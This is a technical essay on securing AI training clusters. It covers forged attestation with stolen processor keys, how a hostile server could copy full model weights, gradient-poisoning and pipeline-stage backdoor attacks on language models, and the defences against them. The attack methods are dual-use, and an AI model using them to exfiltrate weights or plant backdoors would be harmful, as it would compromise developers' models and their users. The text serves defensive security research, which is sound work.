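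If a training cluster accepts any genuine Intel processor with the right measurements, an attacker can buy a server with one and steal its attestation key at home. The attacker then generates a key pair, forges a report containing the approved measurements and a hash of the public key, and adds GPU reports from a rented machine. The key server accepts this evidence and sends the attacker the cluster key, encrypted with the attacker's public key.

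CCF ties a node's public key to its attestation evidence, which stops an ordinary relay attack. This does not stop an attacker who has stolen an attestation key, because they can sign a report containing their own public key.

A month before TEE.fail, researchers demonstrated this kind of admission with WireTap, an attack on older Intel servers. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, they got a signing key in under 45 minutes. They used a forged attestation to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its users' data private, and received the secret seed its nodes share. They recommended that such networks stop admitting arbitrary machines.

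A training cluster is harder to join than a public blockchain because its network is private. An outsider with the cluster key would still have to obtain encrypted checkpoints or recorded traffic to decrypt. But the stolen attestation key works on any machine, so an intruder who has hacked one server in the cluster could use it to forge evidence that the server is uncompromised, without entering the building.

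### What one member can read

What a hostile member learns depends partly on how the training software divides the model. In fully sharded data parallelism, each GPU permanently stores only a small share of the weights. Before computing a layer, it gathers the rest of that layer's weights from the other GPUs and discards them afterward.

A model with 405 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 810 gigabytes. If the model is divided evenly among 16,384 GPUs, each stores about 49 megabytes. But every GPU receives all 810 gigabytes during each training step, one layer at a time. A hostile server that saves each layer instead of discarding it has the whole model after one step. It could send the copy out over a one-gigabit connection in under two hours.

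It would get a working model from the stolen weights, but not everything needed to continue the training. Each GPU receives the summed gradients only for its own share of the weights, and the optimizer's running averages for that share stay on that GPU.

Pipeline parallelism exposes less, because each server holds only one stage of consecutive layers and passes its results to the next. If each copy of the model is spread over 16 servers, as in the launch example, a hostile server can read one sixteenth of the weights, or about 51 gigabytes. Tensor parallelism splits the calculations within a layer, usually among the GPUs of one server, so a single hostile GPU could read about 6 gigabytes.

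The same division limits each server's access to the training data. With 128 copies of the model, a server in the first stage reads about 1/128 of the text. A server in a middle stage receives only intermediate results, although these may reveal something about the text.

A server that changes stages can collect more. If the software assigned stages at random after every interruption, the average number of assignments before one server had seen all 16 would be

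$$16 \times \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{16}\right) \approx 54$$

At the Llama 3 run's rate of one unexpected interruption every 3.1 hours, that takes about a week. The collected stages would date from different days, so they might not work perfectly together, but late in a run the differences would be small. The operator can prevent this collection by returning each server to the same stage after a restart.

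### One key or many

Dividing the model does little good if one key protects all of it. A server that computes only the third stage can still decrypt a complete checkpoint if every part uses the same cluster key and the server can reach the files. The secrecy of the whole model then depends on the least secure member. If each of 2,048 servers independently has a one in 10,000 chance of being compromised during the run, the chance that the key leaks is

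$$1 - 0.9999^{2048} \approx 0.185$$

Secret Network's main design has this weakness because all its validators, the machines that process its transactions, share one master key. Chuang and colleagues extracted one validator's private key from its enclave and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the private data of the entire network. The validator they attacked was properly attested, so they did not need to forge an attestation report.

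With separate keys, a similar theft would expose much less. A key service can derive one key for each group of servers:

$$k_{g,e} = \mathrm{KDF}(K, g, e)$$

Here $K$ is a master key that never leaves the service, $g$ is the group and $e$ is the membership epoch. A server with the key for stage 3 cannot compute $K$ or the key for stage 4. When a spare replaces a server in stage 3, the service gives the spare only the key for that stage.

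In the example, 16 stage keys would protect the checkpoints and the traffic among the 128 servers working on each stage. Servers in neighboring stages of the same copy also exchange data, which requires another

$$128 \times 15 = 1{,}920$$

keys, one for each connection. Giving every pair of the 2,048 servers its own key would take almost 2.1 million, most of which would never carry any traffic. The data store could also encrypt each copy's share of the training text separately.

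If all members of the cluster prove their identity with one shared key, a thief who steals it can pose as any of them. Giving each server its own key lets the operator cut off the thief by rejecting only that key.

Separate keys do much less for a job that uses fully sharded data parallelism across the entire cluster, because every member needs all the weights. They still protect the rest of the training data and any checkpoints from before the hostile server joined, but they do not stop an admitted server from damaging the model through its gradients. The master key also becomes the most valuable target in the cluster. A small CCF service could hold it, but CCF runs on the same Intel and AMD processors, so its few machines would need especially strict physical protection.

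### Lists of known processors

The most direct defense is to accept reports only from processors on a list. Each Intel and AMD server processor has a unique identifier, which appears in its report or in the manufacturer's certificate. An attacker can't get around the list by forging reports, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the stolen key to the processor it came from. A report from the attacker's own server would therefore be valid but have an unlisted identifier.

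*TEE Anchor* turns such a list into certificates. The owner of the machines uses its own key to sign each processor's identifier, and the verifier checks this certificate along with the usual evidence. The scheme does not certify the attestation key because that key changes with every security update. In tests, the extra check took about five milliseconds, so checking 2,048 servers one after another would add about 11 seconds.

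Manufacturers have similar schemes. AMD can give a registered cloud provider a signing key that identifies the provider in its reports. On Milan, this key reaches the processor through a channel protected by the older attestation key, so, as Shen and Qin note, it is only as secure as the older key. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let any owner sign for its machines, but they work only with Intel's own technology.

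A list fails if someone attacks a machine that belongs on it. A technician could do this inside the data center, or a reseller could steal the machine's key before delivery. *TEE Anchor* suggests resetting a server's attestation data when it arrives, if the hardware allows it, so that a key stolen earlier becomes useless. The list must also record which GPUs belong with which processor, or an attacker could pair a forged processor report with GPUs elsewhere in the cluster.

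Revocation helps only after someone discovers the theft, and until then the stolen key looks normal. The manufacturer can revoke a stolen key for everyone, but it first has to receive a report and act on it. An owner with its own certificates can revoke one within milliseconds. Revocation cannot recover weights that the attacker has already copied.

### Evidence of where a machine is

A developer who rents servers may want proof that the machines are in the provider's data center, even without a list of their processors. *Proof of Cloud* combines the processor's report with one from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified. It checks that the measurements in the two reports agree and come from the same machine. The developer relies on the processor's maker to vouch for the protected environment and on the provider to vouch for the machine's location.

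The prototype runs on Intel servers at Google Cloud. AMD's SEV-SNP lacks the registers for recording software that loads after launch, so the design would not work there without changes. Signing the TPM report adds roughly 300 to 550 milliseconds. A stolen Intel key would weaken the scheme, since the attacker could write matching measurements into the processor's report. The attestation would then depend mainly on the provider's TPM.

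The scheme assumes the provider is a neutral party that would lose more in reputation than it could gain by attacking its own hardware. That is plausible for a large cloud company as a whole, but less so for a bribed technician or a provider whose government orders it to cooperate. Frontier weights might be valuable enough to motivate such a bribe or order.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance instead keeps a shared, append-only registry of processors and their locations. Members may have to witness a machine in person, and a majority must approve each addition. This process could suit a cluster's original servers if the operator registered the spares at the same time, but it would be far too slow for a machine that arrives during a training run.

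Apple uses roots of trust from two vendors on Google Cloud hardware. This would help against a single stolen key, because a thief with Intel's key would still need to defeat the other vendor's chip.

### If the signature scheme itself fails

TEE.fail steals keys from one machine at a time. A mathematical break in a signature scheme would be much worse, because an attacker could compute private keys from public certificates without touching any hardware. Lists of approved processors would no longer help, since the attacker could forge evidence that appears to come from a processor on the list.

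AI models have begun to find such weaknesses. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks found with one of the company's models. One significantly weakens HAWK, a candidate signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other works against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher.

Neither attack affects any system in use, so neither is a reason to doubt today's attestation schemes. But both are a good reason to ask how quickly a cluster could switch to new signature schemes, since most attestation hardware uses schemes that predate the post-quantum ones. AMD's reports, for example, carry elliptic-curve signatures.

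An identity key fused into a chip is permanent, whereas the software on a web server is relatively easy to change. Some chips derive their signing keys from a fused secret, as in DICE, and new firmware might derive a post-quantum key from the same secret. The manufacturer would then have to certify the new key. If the manufacturer kept a record of the secret, it can compute the new public key itself. Otherwise, the chip's old identity key has to sign the new one, which is safe only while the old signature scheme is still secure.

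The code that checks firmware signatures at startup is often in read-only memory, so the manufacturer cannot add a new signature scheme later. If the old scheme failed, an attacker could sign their own firmware and the chip would accept it. The operator would have to replace the affected chips, and a cluster of 2,048 eight-GPU servers has more than 26,000 of them, not counting those in network cards.

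Post-quantum signatures are also larger. The strongest version of ML-DSA, one of the US post-quantum standards, has signatures of 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for a common elliptic-curve scheme. The keys and signatures in a chain of five certificates, the number an H100 needs, would grow from about 1 to 36 kilobytes. The increase would hardly affect a data-center network, but a small security chip may not have enough memory for the larger chain.

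DMTF added two post-quantum signature standards, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, to SPDM in version 1.4, published in 2025. SPDM devices negotiate their algorithms, so old and new hardware can work together during a transition. Both sides need firmware that supports the new algorithms, and the verifier must eventually reject the old ones, or an attacker could choose a broken scheme. Caliptra 2.0 is an open root-of-trust design backed by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. It includes hardware for ML-DSA and gives a chip both an elliptic-curve and a post-quantum identity, but it can help only with chips that manufacturers build around it.

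Two identities are useful because new schemes can have flaws too, as HAWK did. A verifier that requires both an elliptic-curve and a post-quantum signature remains secure unless both schemes fail. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argued that the middle of the transition is the best time for AI to become good at finding weaknesses in new schemes, since it can expose bad candidates before they are widely used.

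Key release also needs post-quantum cryptography, arguably sooner than signatures do. A signature only has to be secure when the verifier checks it, but an attacker can record an encrypted cluster key today and decrypt it years later. If a cluster's chips cannot yet sign with a post-quantum scheme, the operator could start by changing the encryption that the key server and the nodes use, which is mostly a software update.

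## One malicious worker: corrupting a run through its gradients

A server that joins a training cluster with a stolen attestation key can copy the weights. It can also alter every copy of the model by sending a false gradient. Computer scientists call a worker Byzantine if it may send anything, including values chosen to do harm.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that averaging fails against a single Byzantine worker. The proof takes one line. If the other workers send $g_1$ to $g_{n-1}$ and the attacker wants the average to be $u$, the attacker sends

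$$g_n = n u - (g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_{n-1})$$

The other gradients cancel out, the sum is $nu$, and the average is $u$. Weighting the workers differently does not help, because an attacker with a nonzero weight can divide what it sends by that weight. So no linear rule tolerates even one Byzantine worker.

Suppose five workers train a model with a single weight. Four are honest and send gradients of 1, 3, 4 and 7, which sum to 15 and average 3.75. The fifth, an attacker, can make the average of all five −10 by sending 5 × (−10) − 15 = −65. This exact control requires knowing the other gradients, and Blanchard and colleagues assume the attacker knows them. An attacker who doesn't can still send a number so large that the other gradients barely affect the average.

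### Limiting a gradient's length

Language model training usually already limits the gradient's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), but normally applies the limit to the total, after the all-reduce. In the example, a limit of 1 turns −10 into −1, so the step is smaller but still goes in the attacker's direction.

Limiting the size of each worker's gradient before averaging works better. With a limit of 7, the attacker's −65 becomes −7 and the average is 1.6, which at least has the right sign. Each worker can contribute no more than $\tau/n$ to the average, where $\tau$ is the limit and $n$ is the number of workers.

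The limit protects less when honest workers disagree. If they send 7, −6, 4 and −3, their average is 0.5, and an attacker who sends −7 moves the overall average to −1. In a run with 128 copies of the model, one attacker could reverse the average only if the limit were more than 127 times the length of the honest average, which is unlikely. But the attacker can push slightly in the same direction at every step. Over 10,000 steps, these pushes add up to 10,000 times one push, while random errors of the same size partly cancel and total about 100 times one error.

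If a malicious worker's gradients make the model worse at predicting its training text, the honest workers' gradients will work against the change. The attacker has a better chance with a backdoor, a hidden behavior that never comes up in the training text, such as a harmful response to a secret trigger word.

### Krum and the median

Blanchard and colleagues proposed a rule called Krum, which picks one gradient instead of averaging them. A central server gives each gradient $g_i$ a score:

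$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert^2$$

Here $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ gradients closest to $g_i$, and $f$ is the number of bad workers the rule should tolerate. The server uses the gradient with the lowest score. In the first example, $n$ is 5 and $f$ is 1, so each score covers the two nearest neighbors. The gradient 3 has neighbors 4 and 1 and scores 1 + 4 = 5. The gradients 1, 4 and 7 score 13, 10 and 25, and the attacker's −65 scores 8,980, so Krum picks 3.

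The score ignores distant gradients because, if it counted all of them, several attackers could send far-away values to shift the center of the group, and another could send exactly that center and have it selected.

Krum's guarantee requires $n > 2f + 2$, so five workers can tolerate one attacker and 128 can tolerate 62. It also requires the workers' gradients to be accurate. With 128 workers and one attacker, the proof's formula requires the true gradient to be about 16 times as long as the typical error in one worker's estimate. Each worker in a language model run handles a small share of the batch, so its estimate is probably far less accurate than that. Krum also discards 127 of the 128 gradients. Repeating the selection uses more of them, and theorists are still analyzing one such variant, MultiKrum, as in *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026).

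A coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each gradient entry separately. In the example, the median of −65, 1, 3, 4 and 7 is also 3. A trimmed mean drops the most extreme values of each entry and averages the rest. Bulyan uses Krum repeatedly to select a group of gradients, then takes a trimmed mean of the group. Krum alone may fail to exclude a gradient with a large change to one entry among millions, because the total distance barely changes. Bulyan addresses this weakness but needs at least $4f+3$ workers.

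### Hiding within normal variation

All of these rules look for outliers. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that attackers can do serious damage without being outliers. Honest workers see different data, so their values scatter around the mean. The attackers all shift their values slightly in the same direction, staying within that scatter. If 24 of 50 workers are attackers, they can shift each value by 1.75 standard deviations and probably still control the median.

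Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on a small CIFAR-10 image classifier that reached 59.6% accuracy without attackers. In one experiment, 20% of the workers tried to ruin the model. In another, 24% tried to plant a backdoor that would make the model give a chosen answer whenever a bright square appeared in the corner of an image.

| Rule | Relative fall in accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
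| Plain averaging | 28% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 80.7% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 84.3% |
| Krum | 66% | 95.1% |

Plain averaging did best because it diluted the attackers' values with everyone else's, while Krum could let an attacker decide the entire step. But averaging has no defense against a blunt attack like the −65, so an operator who does not know which attack to expect has no safe choice among these four rules.

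One hostile server among 128 copies is 0.8% of the workers, a smaller share than Baruch and colleagues tested. But against Krum, corrupting 5% of the workers was enough to lower accuracy by a third.

### Rules that remember

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) shows that the median and Krum can fail even with no attackers. In one experiment, a model was trained on images of handwritten digits, where half the images showed one digit and a quarter showed another. Both rules treated gradients from the rarer digits as outliers, and the model learned only the two common ones. Language data also has many rare cases, so these rules could make a language model worse even when every worker is honest.

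They also proved that any rule that ignores which worker sent what in earlier steps has a permanent weakness. There are training problems on which its error stays at least proportional to

$$\frac{\delta \sigma^2}{\mu}$$

however long training lasts. Here $\delta$ is the fraction of bad workers, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the honest gradients, and $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum.

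Their repair has two parts. Each worker sends a running average of its recent gradients, called momentum, instead of the latest gradient alone. Random errors shrink in such an average, but a constant shift does not. If each new gradient has a weight of 1%, the errors shrink about 14-fold, so a shift of one standard deviation grows to about 14 and is easy to see. The server then applies centered clipping, which limits how far each worker can pull the result away from the previous step's result $v$:

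$$v_{new} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (m_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert m_i - v \rVert}\right)$$

Here $m_i$ is the momentum from worker $i$. In CIFAR-10 tests with 25 workers, 5 of them hostile in most of the attacks, this combination came close to the accuracy of training without attackers. The proof for centered clipping covers up to 10% bad workers.

The method assumes that the group of hostile workers stays the same throughout the run. If the group could change at each step, no rule would reach the best solution. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance so that an attacker cannot pose as several workers or return under a new name. An attested membership list provides this registration, but a replacement server starts with no history to judge it by.

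### Why the rules do not fit language model training

Large training runs do not have the reliable central server that Krum needs. In a ring all-reduce, workers pass partial sums to their neighbors, so no machine holds everyone's gradients separately. Each worker also completes the total for one slice of the gradient and sends it to the rest. A hostile worker can send a false total for its slice, even if the software strictly limits individual gradients. It can also skip a limit its own software is supposed to apply.

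Each worker could instead collect one slice of the gradient from all the others and take the median for that slice. This need not increase the data each worker sends, but a hostile worker could still report a false median. To detect that, several workers would have to compute the median for each slice and compare results, which would multiply the traffic.

Fully sharded training makes the problem worse, because a hostile GPU can send the others false values for its own share of the weights. No other GPU has a current copy to compare those values with, and rules for combining gradients do not apply to weights.

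### Attacks on pipeline stages

In pipeline parallelism, a worker sends the next stage its activations (the intermediate results of its layers) and receives gradients in return. A false activation reaches the next stage without any averaging.

Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, tested what one such worker could do. They split a Llama model with one billion weights into four stages, gave an attacker control of the second, and fine-tuned the model on conversations about finance. The attacker never saw the text going in or coming out, and changed only the layers it held. Afterward, adding a trigger word to dangerous requests reduced the share of safe responses from 80% to 6%. The backdoor still worked on more than 60% of the requests after further safety training. The validation loss, the usual measure of progress, hardly changed.

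The attacker knew the starting model and which layers it would hold, as an insider plausibly could. But the experiment covered only fine-tuning of a small model with one copy of each stage. In a run with 128 copies, workers that hold the same stage should have identical weights after every step, so they could compare hashes to find any copy that one worker had changed by itself. This check would add little overhead, but it would not detect false gradients, because they change all the copies equally.

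Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, propose a defense for pipelines spread over computers that different people own. Trusted verifier nodes sit between the stages and compare each worker's messages with a running average from all the workers at that stage. A worker that strays too far repeatedly loses its place. In the main test, 128 workers trained a model with 0.6 billion weights, with eight workers at each of 16 stages and two of every eight malicious. These are some of the final losses, where lower is better:

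| Attack | No checks | With SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Activations replaced with zeros | 11.76 | 3.81 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 7.68 | 3.84 |
| Gradients replaced with random values | 9.60 | 3.82 |
| Signs flipped in 1% of gradient entries | 3.98 | 3.99 |

SENTINEL missed the last attack completely. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that undetected attacks have little effect, and a loss of 3.99 is far below 11.76. But at that loss the model gives the correct next word about 16% less probability on average, which a company paying for a frontier model would not consider small. In a larger test, with 176 workers and four billion weights, SENTINEL caught about 69% of the malicious workers and kept the loss within 0.05 of an honest run.

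SENTINEL also assumes that most workers at each stage are honest, that the first and last stages and the verifiers are honest, and that every worker is honest for the first 1,000 steps. The tests used attacks meant to disrupt training, so they don't show whether SENTINEL would detect a backdoor that barely changes the loss.

### Faulty chips that raise no alarm

Hardware can send false gradients by accident. In silent data corruption, a faulty chip computes a wrong value without reporting an error. Meta attributed six interruptions of the Llama 3 run to silent data corruption, and Google estimated one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models. Attestation does not detect the fault, because a faulty chip with approved firmware produces the same measurements as a healthy one.

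In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues studied 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They paired each with a healthy server and trained identical models on both. Their software gives exactly the same result on any two healthy machines, so any difference came from the faulty hardware.

The errors at any single step were small, at most 5.1% of the gradient's length on the worst server. When models were trained from scratch, their losses looked the same as on healthy servers, but their weights steadily drifted away from those of the healthy servers' models. Fine-tuning an existing model usually went well too, but on one question-answering task, a faulty server caused the loss to jump near the end of training. The finished model got every question wrong, while the healthy server's model scored 91%.

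If random errors can change the weights without affecting the loss, a normal loss curve is poor evidence that nobody has tampered with a run. Unlike a broken chip, an attacker can also choose the direction of the error.

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced faults into models with about 130 million weights. Faults in most forward calculations caused large jumps in the loss that soon faded. Faults in the calculations that decide which earlier words the model pays attention to changed the loss only modestly at first, but did the most lasting damage.

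Testing chips before a run catches only some faults. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance and found that standard stress tests missed more than 60% of defective devices. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), also written with ByteDance, reports that diagnostic suites do better, catching about 70%. By either figure, many defective GPUs pass and then fail on real training data. About 40% of the faults tracked in *SDCs in the Wild* appeared around a year after deployment, so a server that was healthy at admission can develop a fault during the run.

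### Checking by recomputation

Doing a calculation twice and comparing the answers is the most direct check. Ma and colleagues found that checksums, which take less computation, did not detect the errors reliably. Duplicating everything would take half the cluster, so practical systems repeat only part of the work.

Lei and colleagues built AEGIS, a system that looks for suspicious results and then confirms them. It uses a checksum designed for the mixed precision of modern GPUs and takes advantage of calculations that training software already repeats to save memory. When a result looks wrong, AEGIS repeats the calculation while a GPU would otherwise be idle. Over 35 million GPU-hours, it found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs. At that rate, a run on 16,384 GPUs would have an incident about every five days. Most of these incidents had not triggered the training software's own alarms.

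When signs of trouble appear, Zheng and colleagues' system gives two groups of servers the same batch and compares hashes of the results at the boundaries between pipeline stages. This works only if healthy servers produce identical bits, which requires keeping details such as the order of additions fixed. Zheng and colleagues measured no meaningful loss of speed from doing so.

*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes a method that looks for suspicious weight updates and repeats only the latest training step when it finds one. The method limited the damage in models with up to 1.3 billion weights.

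The following systems report what their checks cost:

| Source | What the system recomputes | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | Suspicious calculations | 0.86% on about 10,000 GPUs |
| Xia and colleagues | Part of the attention calculation, at every step | 1.65 to 6.76% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Whole batches, after an alarm | 3% during the check, plus a few extra steps |

These systems look for broken chips, which do not lie about the result of a check. A hostile server could simply report that its two answers matched. To catch it, another machine has to repeat the work:

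1. The worker sends a hash of its gradient, so it can't change its answer later.
2. The operator's software randomly picks a worker to check.
3. A trusted machine gets the same batch directly from the data store, recomputes the gradient and compares the hashes.

Ma and colleagues suggest something similar for faulty chips, an extra "shadow" copy of the model that repeats one worker's calculations at each step. With 128 copies, one more adds about 0.8% to the computing cost. A copy that cheated at every step would get away with it for 128 steps on average, or about 11 minutes at five seconds per step. If it cheated at $k$ steps, its chance of escaping would be

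$$\left(\frac{127}{128}\right)^k$$

which is 2% for 500 steps but 92% for 10. Random checks therefore work well against slow, persistent attacks and poorly against brief ones. A limit on each worker's gradient would restrict what an attacker could achieve in ten steps, so the two defenses complement each other.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) combines random checks and limits in this way, but its purpose is to prove that a company trained its model with the privacy protections it promised. Untrusted GPUs compute the gradients, and a protected program on the processor recomputes a random sample. This added 4.4 to 14.9% to the training time of language models, whereas training entirely on the protected processor took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as usual.

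They also found that a cheater could exploit rounding. CPUs and GPUs round numbers differently, so the checker has to accept small differences, and a cheater can hide small changes within them. Their design tracks these differences and limits the total. A training cluster could avoid most of the problem by running the checks on the same model of GPU with deterministic software, since the checker could then require the results to match bit for bit.

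### If attestation fails

Attestation is meant to keep hostile workers out before they send any gradients. If a server runs the approved program in protected memory on genuine hardware, its owner cannot choose the gradients it sends. The cluster can then use ordinary all-reduce at full speed, without trying to outvote hostile workers.

If an attacker uses a stolen key or exploits a bug to take over one attested server, that server's results will differ from what the approved program would produce. Recomputing them on another machine can reveal the difference, unless the attacker controls that machine too. The operator then has to remove the server and return to a checkpoint from before its results were corrupted.

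Recomputation cannot help if the approved program is malicious or has a flaw that corrupts training. Every server runs the same code and computes the same wrong gradient, so the median is wrong, the workers agree with one another, and the second calculation matches the first. Reviewers have to find the problem in the code before they approve its measurement. Testing the finished model might also catch it, but the tests have to look for hidden triggers, because the backdoor that Ersoy and colleagues planted barely affected the validation loss.
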